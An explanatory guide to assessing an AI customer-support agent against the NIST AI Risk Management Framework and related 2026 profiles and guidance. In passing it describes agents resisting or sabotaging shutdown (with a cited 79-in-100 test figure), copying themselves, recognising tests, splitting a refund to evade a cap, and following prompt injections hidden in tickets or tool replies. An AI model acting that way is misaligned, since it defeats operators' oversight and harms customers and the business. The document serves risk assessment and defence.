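# Assessing the risks of an AI agent before deployment with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

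## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and what an AI agent is

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and treating the risks of AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Organisations of any size or sector can use it if they design, build, buy or run AI systems.

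Few organisations at that time ran AI agents, meaning AI systems that look things up, send messages, change records or spend money on their own. Many do now, and they often use the framework to decide whether an agent is fit for release. It suits this purpose fairly well, though organisations have to fill in a good deal themselves.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model combined with tools, data, memory and instructions so that it can plan and act towards a goal. NIST has asked developers and security researchers how they protect such systems. Its notice, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as having "at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Scaffolding is ordinary program code that passes text to the model, reads the reply, carries out any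 action the reply specifies and feeds the result back, repeating these steps until the task ends.

A hypothetical support agent for an online shop answers customer tickets and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The scaffolding sends the ticket to the model along with the shop's standing instructions, and the model replies with a request to look up the order. The scaffolding runs the lookup and returns the price and delivery date. The model requests the refund policy, then a refund. If the amount exceeds a limit, the scaffolding holds the request until an employee approves it. Otherwise the payment system sends the money, and the model writes the customer a reply.

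Most agents have roughly the same parts as this one:

- a model, which produces each reply or request for action
- instructions from the operator, which set out the task and its limits
- tools, such as the order lookup and the refund function
- data the agent reads, here the tickets, orders and policy documents
- memory, which carries information from one step or one ticket to the next
- scaffolding, which runs the loop and enforces hard limits
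- an approval step, where a person can stop an action

Each of these is a component, and the combined system is all of them working together in the setting where the agent will run. Larger agents may also contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

NIST limited its request to systems whose actions cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and left out chatbots and document-search systems that are not set up to act autonomously. By that test, a bot that explains the shop's refund policy is not an agent, but it would become one if it could also issue refunds, even with the same model.

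In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven legal and policy frameworks with the technical documentation of six AI developers, and concluded that regulators keep confusing the power of a model with the structure built around it. In their account, a very large model that only writes text has no agency, while a small, old model has plenty if it runs in a loop and can write to a database. They also argue that one model with tools and a goal is enough to count as "agentic AI". They reject the narrower usage of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, which reserves the term for systems that coordinate several agents.

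They go too far in treating autonomy as a difference in structure and never a matter of degree. A support agent that needs approval for every refund may run the same loop as one that needs approval for none, but a shop would not consider them equally risky. An assessor therefore has to record both the agent's structure and how much freedom it has. Still, their main advice, to look at the permissions and the surrounding code before the name of the model, is sound.

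Osmond and Jego also note that the framework doesn't define agentic AI separately. Agents fall under the general definition of an AI system. NIST's slide set *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* defines this as an "engineered or machine-based system" whose outputs influence real or virtual environments and which operates with varying levels of autonomy. The definition is broad enough to cover the support agent, but it doesn't address what sets an agent apart, such as its tools and permissions.

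### Where the framework came from

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory developed it through a request for information, several drafts for public comment and workshops. More than 240 organisations and individuals contributed. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* describes the framework as "intended for voluntary use". NIST does not license AI systems or fine anyone for ignoring the framework, although laws and contracts can give the framework indirect force.

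The first part of the document explains how to think about risk and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such a system should work accurately and consistently, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and accidents, have people who are openly accountable for it, produce outputs that users can understand, protect privacy, and treat people fairly by controlling harmful bias. The second part contains the Core, which is the practical half of the document. AGORA's archived copy, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, reproduces the Core in plain text.

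NIST warns against treating the seven characteristics in isolation. Improving one can damage another, and trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristic". If the support agent answers 99% of tickets correctly but occasionally shows one customer another customer's address, its accuracy does not make up for the leak.

### The four functions

The Core divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function has numbered categories and subcategories, so MAP 4.1 is the first subcategory in the fourth category of Map. Each subcategory describes an outcome, and the organisation decides how to achieve it. NIST also publishes a companion Playbook of suggested actions, which, like the framework, is voluntary.

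Govern covers the whole organisation. Managers set policies, assign roles, train staff, keep an inventory of AI systems and plan for the failure of outside suppliers. Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. An organisation with several agents does most of this once and then maintains it.

In Map, a team works out what the system is for, who will use it, who else it could affect and what could go wrong. Much of this is desk work and interviews. By the end, the team should know enough to decide initially whether to go ahead, before anyone has paid for a large round of testing.

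The Measure function covers testing, which NIST calls for before deployment and regularly during operation, using quantitative methods, qualitative methods or both. Under MEASURE 1.3, assessments should involve people who did not build the system, either internal experts or independent assessors. Under MEASURE 1.1, teams should write down the risks they will not or cannot measure, a step they could easily skip.

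In the Manage function, the organisation uses the findings to rank its risks and choose a response to each serious one, which can mean reducing, transferring (to an insurer, for example), avoiding or accepting the risk. Manage also covers the decision to proceed, the plans for handling incidents and the means of switching a system off.

NIST does not prescribe a fixed order for this work. The Core states that "Actions do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may pick the subcategories that fit their resources. NIST expects most users to start with Map after putting Govern in place, then move to Measure or Manage, going back whenever they learn something new. Because of this flexibility, a customer learns very little from a supplier's claim to "follow the AI RMF" unless the supplier also names the subcategories it applied and shows the evidence for each.

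### How NIST defines risk

In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the framework, risk is a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the size of its consequences. NIST adapted the wording from ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management. Consequences can be good or bad. For harmful events NIST adds that risk is a function of two things, the magnitude of the harm and the likelihood that it will occur. In symbols,

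R = f(p, m)

where p is the likelihood and m the magnitude of the harm. NIST never says what f is.

The obvious choice of f is multiplication, but it can give the same score to risks that differ greatly in severity. Suppose the support agent pays out a needless $50 refund on one ticket in 100, and exposes customer records, at a cost of $50,000, on one ticket in 100,000. Multiplying likelihood by cost gives 50 cents a ticket for each risk, yet a shop might easily absorb the refunds and be badly hurt by the leak. A choice of f that gives extra weight to severe harm would rate the leak higher. Organisations can use several scoring methods to turn findings into a rating, and NIST leaves the choice of method, like the choice of metrics and thresholds, to human judgement.

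The framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. An organisation should follow any limits that a regulator or industry body has already set, and define a reasonable tolerance of its own if there are none.

MAP 1.5 calls for the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance. MEASURE 2.6, the subcategory on safety, then calls for a demonstration that the system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Without a documented tolerance, there is no threshold for the safety test. The timing also matters, because an organisation that sets its tolerance after seeing the test results can always choose a level that the system meets.

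The one exception to this latitude is a system that presents unacceptable risk. NIST writes that its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. NIST's examples are severe harm that is already occurring, significant harm that is imminent and the presence of catastrophic risk, and few customer-support agents will come close to any of these.

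The framework defines "residual risk" in two ways. The opening chapter defines it as "risk remaining after risk treatment", a definition borrowed from an ISO vocabulary, while MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". If the shop caps each refund at $100, fraud below the cap is still possible, so it counts as residual risk under the ISO definition. Under a literal reading of MANAGE 1.4, someone could argue that the shop has mitigated refund fraud and has nothing left to report. The ISO definition is therefore safer to use. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards apply.

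NIST is frank about how hard all of this is to measure. Several of the difficulties it lists apply directly to agents:

- The organisation often buys the model from a supplier, which may not disclose how it measured risk or may have used different measures.
- Results from a controlled test can differ from what happens in real use.
- A system that replaces human work needs a human baseline for comparison. The shop would have to know how often its own staff issue wrong refunds, and many shops have never counted.

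NIST adds that a failure to measure a risk does not make the risk high or low. Assessors tend to forget that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily low, and can be wrongly reassured by an empty cell in a risk register.

### The subcategories that carry a pre-deployment assessment

Six categories matter most when an organisation assesses an agent before release, although it could work through every subcategory. For each one, the table gives the framework's wording, taken from the category or from the subcategory in brackets, and what it would mean for the support agent.

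| Category | Wording in the framework | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1, context | "Context is established and understood" | Who writes to the shop, which laws apply to refunds and personal data, how much risk the shop accepts |
| MAP 3, scope | "Targeted application scope is specified and documented" (MAP 3.3) | Which tickets the agent handles and when an employee steps in |
| MAP 4, components | "Risks and benefits are mapped for all components of the AI system" | The risks of the bought-in model, the refund tool and the memory, with the controls on each |
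| MAP 5, impacts | "Likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact" (MAP 5.1) | How often a wrong refund or a leaked address could occur, and how much harm it would do |
| MEASURE 2, testing | "AI systems are evaluated for trustworthy characteristics" | Test results from conditions close to the real ticket queue |
| MANAGE 1, decision | "whether its development or deployment should proceed" (MANAGE 1.1) | A decision by a named manager, with the remaining risks on record |

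MEASURE 2 is the largest of these, with thirteen subcategories. For an agent that handles money and personal data, the ones on realistic test conditions (2.3), reliability (2.5), safety (2.6), security (2.7) and privacy (2.10) will take up most of the time. Under MEASURE 2.6, the system should also fail safely, "particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The support agent could do this by passing a ticket to an employee when the refund policy doesn't cover it. MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring in production, which can only begin after release, but the team has to build the logging beforehand.

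MAP 2 adds a short record of the tasks the system performs and the limits of its knowledge, which fits beside the scope. The table omits Govern because most of its outcomes apply to the organisation rather than to any one agent. A team that finds no risk tolerance, no inventory of AI systems and no executive willing to sign has a Govern problem that more testing of the agent won't fix.

### The framework in December 2026

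Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST is revising it. The agency's framework page carried a notice of the revision in June 2026, and in August NIST wrote in its resource centre that a revised version was in progress. NIST had released no public draft by early December.

The revision stems from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a practitioner's guide published in March on a commercial template site, reports that the four functions remain intact, but such a site is weak evidence of what NIST will eventually publish. If the changes stay within those instructions, they are most likely to affect GOVERN 3 (workforce diversity), MAP 1.2 (which mentions demographic diversity) and perhaps MEASURE 2.12 (environmental impact). The six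 categories in the table would stay largely the same. An organisation has little reason to delay an assessment until the new version arrives, but it should record which version it used.

NIST has been adding documents to supplement the framework, including profiles, which adapt it to one technology, sector or use. The Generative AI Profile of 26 July 2024 covers risks that generative models create or worsen, and proposes actions for managing them. It applies directly to the support agent because its model is generative. A reprint in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* shows that the profile keeps the framework's definition of risk and that NIST expects to add more risks and actions as evidence comes in. Profiles written specifically for agents came later, as did NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative.

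A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out NIST's plan for it on 7 April. The profile is meant to help operators of essential services choose risk management practices and give suppliers requirements they can act on. The note's examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously, with tested and verified guardrails. It also emphasises needs that an online shop rarely has, such as deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same action) and equipment that fails safely. A concept note contains no requirements, so an electricity company assessing an agent today still has to work from version 1.0.

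In August 2026, NIST published a draft on testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments on it until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the framework's umbrella term for checking that a system works as intended.

Some of these documents now have different names. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI and that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

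NIST applied the order to its current projects but not to earlier publications. Its security project for AI systems, COSAiS, became COSIS, according to a 20 October notice on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The agency's centre for AI standards and testing, which issued the January request on agents as CAISI, now appears as CAISSI in documents such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Document numbers can change too. The 2025 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning was NIST AI 100-2, but NIST (2026) announced the draft of the next edition in November as SP 2400-102. The risk framework still had its old title on NIST's topic page after the agency renamed that page "Super intelligence". Other agencies have been less consistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among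 federal agencies*, found some still writing "AI" in December. A search for federal guidance on agents should therefore include both "AI" and "super intelligence".

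## What the framework leaves out for agents, and the profiles that add it

An assessor can fit most of an agent's risks somewhere in the framework's subcategories, but none of the subcategories mentions the things that make an agent risky, such as its permissions or the memory it carries from one ticket to the next. An assessor who works only from the text may never think to check them.

### Gaps in the subcategories

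The framework does not define agents separately, which matters when an organisation draws up its inventory of AI systems under GOVERN 1.6. A shop might list the model it buys as one entry, even though its support team has connected the model to the refund function and its marketing team uses it only to draft newsletters. The entry would not show that one of these two systems can spend money.

Delegated permissions are a more serious omission. MAP 3.3 covers the system's intended scope and MEASURE 2.7 its security, but neither addresses the authority that people delegate to software. The support agent probably works through an account that can open every order in the shop, while a customer should see only their own. If the agent looks up whatever order number appears in a ticket, any customer can use it to see other people's orders. An assessor should compare the agent's permissions with those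 of the person it is serving, but no subcategory calls for that comparison.

Tools fall under MAP 4, which covers all components, including third-party software. But a refund function that is fairly safe when an employee operates it becomes riskier when a model decides when to issue a refund and for how much, and a list of components won't show this. MAP 2.1, where the team records the system's tasks and methods, gives classifiers, generative models and recommenders as examples, but not models that call tools in a loop.

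The framework also does not address persistent memory separately, although its subcategories on security and privacy (MEASURE 2.7 and 2.10) apply to it. Suppose a customer writes, "As agreed, I never have to return items", and the agent stores this as a fact. The next month, the agent relies on that note and issues a refund without requiring a return. A test that starts every ticket with an empty memory would miss this fault.

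The framework also doesn't address agents that create other agents. During a product recall, the support agent might start ten temporary sub-agents, each refunding a batch of orders. They would exist for a few minutes and never be added to the inventory of AI systems. MANAGE 2.4 calls for a way to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, but it doesn't specify whether switching off the support agent must also stop the sub-agents.

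An organisation can fill each of these gaps by adding a question under the nearest subcategory. A profile for agents supplies some of these questions.

### The Berkeley profile

The most detailed profile for agents is the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published in February 2026. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan R. Murphy and Charlotte Yuan wrote it. Five of the six also worked on the earlier *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), which covers the kind of large model on which many agents run.

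The new profile builds on the framework and keeps its four functions. Like the framework, it is voluntary, because a university centre has no power to impose it on organisations. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), an article on a marketing news site, nevertheless describes much of the profile's content as things it "mandates".

The Berkeley team sorts the risks into seven categories. Some are familiar risks that grow when software acts alone. Memory makes an agent more likely to leak personal data, and one agent's factual error can spread when other agents reuse it. Malicious instructions can spread between cooperating agents like a computer worm. Other risks hardly arise for a model that only writes text. An agent might act faster than anyone can monitor, acquire resources, copy itself or undermine attempts to shut it down. The team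 also warns that models can recognise when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

An online shop can leave part of this to others. For example, the company that trains the model is the one to remove weapons data from the training set. The table lists some of the recommendations that a deployer could act on before release, and its last column applies them to the support agent. The Map entry draws on Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critical essay from March 2026, and the other entries draw on PPC Land's account.

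| Function | Recommendation | What the shop would have ready |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Write policies on delegated decisions, tool access and sub-goals, and assign an autonomy level | A rule on which refunds the agent may decide alone |
| Map | Set human checkpoints, triggered by time unsupervised, number of calls to other software or out-of-scope requests | A limit on tool calls per ticket, after which an employee takes over |
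| Measure | Test under partial outages, deadlines and sudden changes, and compare results with human performance | Results from a test in which the order lookup fails halfway, and the staff's own error rate |
| Manage | Grant the least access the task needs, and prepare automatic and manual shutdown | A payment credential that works only for refunds, and a rehearsed way to revoke it |

The autonomy levels run from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where users only observe. At L4 and L5, the team wants emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions. It also wants oversight to increase with the degree of agency.

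Still, a single level fits the support agent badly. The agent needs approval only for large refunds, so an assessor could justify a lower level for these than for the small refunds it issues on its own. The cautious choice is to give the whole agent the level of its least supervised action that could do real harm.

To limit misinformation, the profile recommends that a human approve and validate any external-facing communication. Taken literally, this would require an employee to read every reply to a customer, and the shop would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. The shop could reasonably require approval only for some replies, such as those that promise money or discuss an injury, and check the rest automatically. It should then record that it departed from the recommendation and why.

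Logging involves a similar compromise. The Berkeley team wants automatic records of an agent's dealings with systems, tools and data, since without them nobody can reconstruct what went wrong. It concedes that such records can amount to continuous surveillance, so it recommends logging only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting the logs and limiting how long the organisation keeps them. For the shop, that might mean recording the order number and the refund decision but not the customer's full message. But an investigator looking into a prompt injection would want that message, so the shop might keep it for a few weeks and the decision for longer.

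The profile also assigns duties to vendors and buyers. Vendors should be open about the risks in their workflows. Buyers should put agent-specific safeguards in their contracts and require suppliers to disclose autonomy levels. This is useful to a company that buys a ready-made agent, because it has the most leverage over the supplier before signing the contract.

### Would the controls work?

The Stanford Law School essay describes the profile as the most comprehensive public framework for agent risks, but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". According to the essay, human checkpoints, shutdown and scope limits work only on an agent that pauses for review, lets itself be switched off and stays within a scope fixed in advance. Some of the essay's objections are good, even though it promotes an alternative, a catalogue of 48 controls called the AI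 Life Cycle Core Principles.

The essay first criticizes the checkpoint under MAP 3.5. The author is right that the review can come too late, as when a checkpoint triggers after 20 tool calls but the agent pays a bad refund on the fourth. But the author also claims that agents don't execute in discrete steps where anyone could insert a checkpoint. This is wrong for an agent like the shop's, because its scaffolding can stop at any tool request. The approval gate that the author proposes before sensitive actions relies on the same pause.

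According to PPC Land, some of the profile's controls apply before an agent acts, including mandatory human review when it attempts a high-risk action and validation of its plan before execution. The objection is stronger for agents that write and run their own code, because one approved step can then contain dozens of actions.

According to the essay, the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 cases out of 100. The essay doesn't name the models or describe the test conditions, so a shop can't use the figure to predict how its own agent would behave. The figure is still reason enough not to rely on a shutdown that needs the agent's cooperation.

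The Berkeley team recommends safeguards against agents that circumvent shutdown. It also recommends treating an agent as untrusted when its reasoning isn't transparent enough, and setting strict external limits on it, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can reach). The author's complaint that the team doesn't explain how shutdown would work on an agent that resists it is therefore only partly fair. The author's own "Agent Kill Switch", an immediate stop with a tamper-proof log, has the same weakness unless the agent can't reach it. For the shop, the most dependable switch is probably at the payment system, where an employee can cancel the agent's credential whatever the model does.

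The essay's strongest argument is about sub-agents. Stopping a parent agent doesn't cancel the tasks it has handed out or revoke the access keys it has shared. The profile has relevant measures, such as securing delegation, dividing up complex tasks and isolating agents' traffic from other traffic. These limit how far damage spreads, but they don't by themselves stop ten sub-agents that are already paying refunds. An organisation whose agent can create others needs a shutdown procedure that covers all of them, and should test it before release.

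The author's last objection is that the profile recommends permissions set in advance, even though its MAP 3.3 acknowledges that an agent's scope can expand and contract with its objectives. This is less of a contradiction than the author suggests. A fixed $100 cap on each refund in the payment system holds however the agent's plans change, and someone also has to write the author's proposed allow-list of approved actions in advance. But the cap can't prevent an agent from paying $90 a hundred times. The shop would do well to copy the limiter in the author's catalogue, which restricts the frequency and total cost of actions.

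The Berkeley team concedes much of this. It acknowledges that agents can work in greater volume and at greater speed than people can review, and that existing risk frameworks focus too heavily on the model. It considers many measurement techniques underdeveloped, especially for deception and for behaviour that emerges when agents interact. It also expects agents to cost more to manage than general-purpose AI, and warns that competition may lead companies to skimp on managing risk. But acknowledging that oversight may fail doesn't make a checkpoint effective, so an assessor should demand a test result for each control before counting it as a safeguard.

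### The Cloud Security Alliance draft and NIST's own work

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, produced a draft agentic profile of the NIST framework in March 2026. Berkeley has published its profile as a finished document. NIST issued neither profile. An organisation can borrow ideas from the Alliance's draft but should cite them as proposals.

The draft also reported that NIST planned a profile for late 2026 on agent interoperability, the ability of agents to work with one another and with other systems. No such profile appears to have come out by early December, and NIST didn't mention one when it launched its work on agent standards.

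That work began with the January 2026 request for information. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the topics included weaknesses specific to agents, human supervision and escalation, secure development, and logging and incident response. Comments closed on 9 March. The request created no duties, though Pillsbury notes that NIST's voluntary work often influences procurement requirements and what regulators expect, particularly in finance.

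NIST followed it on 17 February with the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents connect to other systems, and research on agent security and identity. The research includes a concept paper on how agents prove who they are, and NIST staff have since written about agent identity in posts such as Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

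NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme's own page, adds that the agency will look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines to help fill them. The agency also plans security evaluations that consumers could use to compare products. These would be very useful to a shop choosing between two support agents, which now has to rely mostly on what each supplier chooses to publish.

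The planned control overlays would be more directly usable in an assessment. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, which many organisations already apply to ordinary computer systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains. An overlay for agents might, for instance, take a general control on access rights and specify how often the shop must review the agent's access to customer records.

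NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. When it renamed the project COSIS in October 2026, the only outline available for download was for predictive AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess credit. Even a finished agent overlay would cover only part of an assessment, because the project is about protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. If the support agent misreads the returns policy and refunds the wrong customers, with no attacker involved, that is mainly a reliability problem.

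NIST has published more on how agents fail. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines an agent, which the framework does not, in much the same terms as the January request.

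The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls, without direction from the operator or an attacker. An example could be the support agent deciding on its own to split a $180 refund into two $90 payments to get under the cap. The same split would not count if a customer's hidden instruction caused it, because an attacker would have directed it. The shop's incident records should distinguish the two cases because they need different remedies, even though the loss is the same.

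In November, NIST announced a draft new edition of its catalogue of attacks. NIST says the new edition concentrates on attacks against agentic systems and indexes them separately. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December, but assessors can already use the index to find test cases for prompt injection and similar attacks.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to version 1.0, for public comment. The illustration on the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so an assessment organised around these four functions should need little rearrangement to fit the new version.

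## Recording the agent's scope, authority and integrations

An assessment begins with a written record of what the agent is for, what it may do and what it connects to. Every later step relies on this record. Testers need it to check limits, such as the largest refund the agent may issue, and managers need it to weigh the risk of each connected tool.

Recording an agent's scope, authority and integrations falls under MAP 1, 2 and 3 and the inventory in GOVERN 1.6. The framework does not provide a form for this record, but a workable one has a section for each of the three.

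The team should fill in this record from the systems' actual settings, because design documents and the agent's instructions can be wrong. Suppose the instructions limit refunds to $200, but the software allows refunds up to $5,000. The team should record the agent's authority as $5,000, since the model may misread its instructions or a customer may persuade it to ignore them.

The support agent and everything in its record are invented for this example. The agent handles 10,000 tickets a month for an online shop. It looks up customers' accounts, issues refunds of up to $5,000 each without approval, and uses a third-party scheduling tool to book courier collections for returned goods. The shop could set a much lower refund cap, such as $100, but it first wants to know whether it can release the agent as it is.

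### Scope

| Field | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks | Answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns; look up accounts; issue refunds; book collections |
| Excluded tasks | Injury claims, legal threats, changes to a customer's address or payment details, requests for passwords or card numbers |
| Users | Customers, software agents that write on their behalf, and employees who take over tickets |
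| Data | Names, addresses, order histories, ticket text and attachments |
| Knowledge limits | Cannot inspect the goods; cannot settle cases that the refund policy doesn't cover |
| Foreseeable misuse | False claims of damage, requests for other people's orders, instructions hidden in tickets |

The record should describe the agent's intended tasks specifically. "Handle customer queries" covers almost anything a customer might type, so a tester couldn't use it to judge whether the agent had exceeded its scope.

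Excluded tasks should be recorded as carefully as permitted ones. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules. Each rule should also specify which employee takes over the task. Without that instruction, if a customer writes that a kettle burned her hand, the agent may simply offer her a refund instead of passing the ticket to the right person.

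The entry for users includes other people's software, such as a customer's agent. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post on agent identity by two of the agency's staff, warns that businesses may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer, especially if the customer has given the agent a password. The shop therefore can't assume that a person wrote the ticket or will read the answer.

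The shop's support staff are probably the best source on misuse, because they know how customers have tried to cheat them. NIST's passage on robustness, which AGORA reproduces, also covers uses that nobody anticipated. A team can't list those in advance, but it can decide what the agent should do with a ticket that fits none of the listed tasks, and the obvious choice is to pass it to an employee.

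The team should also ask whether each task needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. If a third of the tickets are about where a parcel is, a better tracking page might resolve them without a model. That comparison belongs under MAP 3, which covers the expected benefits and the cost of errors.

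The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The support agent's work doesn't meet that standard, because it involves reading home addresses and can include paying out thousands of dollars. Taken strictly, the advice would rule out nearly every agent that works with customer accounts. That seems too cautious for an order lookup, but the advice is much harder to dismiss for a $5,000 refund. If the shop departs from the advice, the record should include its reasons.

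### Authority

For authority, the team lists every action the agent can take and marks it as read, write, spend, delete or delegate (having another agent act). Keeping these apart prevents the common mistake of granting delete access along with write access. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its write access also lets it delete files. If the organisation had listed deletion separately, somebody would have had to explain why a patching agent needed it.

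| Action | Permission | Limit | Reversible? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an account | Read | None: every account in the shop | No, once a customer has seen the data | None |
| Reply to a customer | Write | Replies only to open tickets | No, though the shop can send a correction | None |
| Issue a refund | Spend | $5,000 each without approval; no monthly total | Rarely, if the customer won't pay it back | An employee, above $5,000 |
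| Book or cancel a collection | Write | None | Yes, until the courier sets out | None |
| Save a note about a customer | Write | No expiry date | Yes, if somebody finds the note | None |
| Delete account records | Delete | No access | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Start sub-agents | Delegate | Ten, for product recalls only | Only if the shop can stop them all | An employee |

The refund line sets no limit on the number of refunds or their total. If each of the month's 10,000 tickets led to one refund of the maximum size, the agent would pay out $50 million. At most shops, the payment account would run out of money first, so its balance is the real limit and the shop should record it too.

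The team should judge reversibility by what the shop could undo in practice. The payment system may allow the shop to cancel a refund, but that is of little use once a fraudster has emptied the receiving account. The team should also review read access, even though reading changes nothing, because the shop can't undo a leak of someone's address.

The approval column should name the approver and estimate how many requests that person will get. If one ticket in five leads to a refund and an employee has to approve every refund, that would be 2,000 requests a month, or about 95 every working day. NIST warns that people who face constant requests start clicking "allow" without thinking, and compares this with attacks in which someone sends login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. The shop's present threshold has the opposite problem. An online shop that sells kettles will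 hardly ever see a refund above $5,000, so the approval step protects almost nothing. The shop could use last year's refunds to pick a threshold that gives its staff perhaps ten requests a day, few enough for them to read each ticket.

### Autonomy levels

Authority is what the agent may do, while autonomy is how much it does unprompted. An agent that drafts replies all night but can't send them has plenty of autonomy but very little authority. A payment program that moves a million dollars each time an employee presses a button has great authority and no autonomy. The record needs to cover both, because restricting one does little to limit the other.

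*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale of five levels, each defined by the role the user keeps. The last column of the table applies the scale to the shop's refunds, with an employee as the user.

| Level | User's role | A refund at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The employee decides, and the agent helps when asked |
| L2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent share the work on the ticket |
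| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the employee's opinion on the evidence |
| L4 | Approver | The agent does the work and stops for permission to pay |
| L5 | Observer | The agent pays, and the employee can watch and stop it |

The support agent is at L5 for refunds up to $5,000 and at L4 for larger refunds. The team should record a level for each action and name the scale it used, because the Berkeley profile's levels start at L0 and other scales may use the same labels differently.

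If the shop records the agent as L5, it should also record who observes it. The agent handles more than 300 tickets a day, so an employee with other duties will see only a small sample. If nobody is assigned to observe it, the shop should say so, since "observer" would otherwise suggest a safeguard that doesn't exist.

### Integrations

The third part lists every tool, data source and other agent, with its owner and which way data and instructions flow. The owner is the person or company that can change the integration or switch it off. Without that name, the shop may lose hours during an incident finding out whom to call.

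| Integration | Owner | Data | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Outside supplier | Tickets and order details go out; replies come back | The shop's instructions go out; requests for action come back |
| Ticket inbox | Customer service | Customers' messages come in; replies go out | Customers' requests come in, from people the shop may not know |
| Order database | IT team | Account and order details come in | The agent sends queries |
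| Refund policy | Customer service | Policy text comes in | Rules for refunds come in |
| Payment system | Finance team | Order numbers and amounts go out; confirmations come back | The agent orders payments |
| Scheduling tool | Outside company | Names, addresses and times go out; bookings come back | The agent requests bookings; the tool's replies may contain instructions |
| Sub-agents | Customer service | Batches of orders go out; results come back | The support agent assigns work |

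Data and instructions need separate columns because a model reads both as text. The scheduling tool should return only a date and a booking number. If it also returned a sentence telling the agent to refund the order, the model might follow it. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions like this in material the agent reads to make it act against its operator's wishes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that a tool with a two-way connection can send more or less arbitrary instructions back to the model. Any row that records incoming outside text therefore marks a possible route for an attack, even if the shop considers it a source of data.

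*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, proposes tracking the origin of prompts and data so that access rules can take it into account. For example, the payment system might accept a refund request based on the shop's own order data, but hold one that followed text from an attachment. This control would be valuable but difficult to build, because a model mixes everything it has read when it writes a request, and the shop may not be able to tell which text prompted it.

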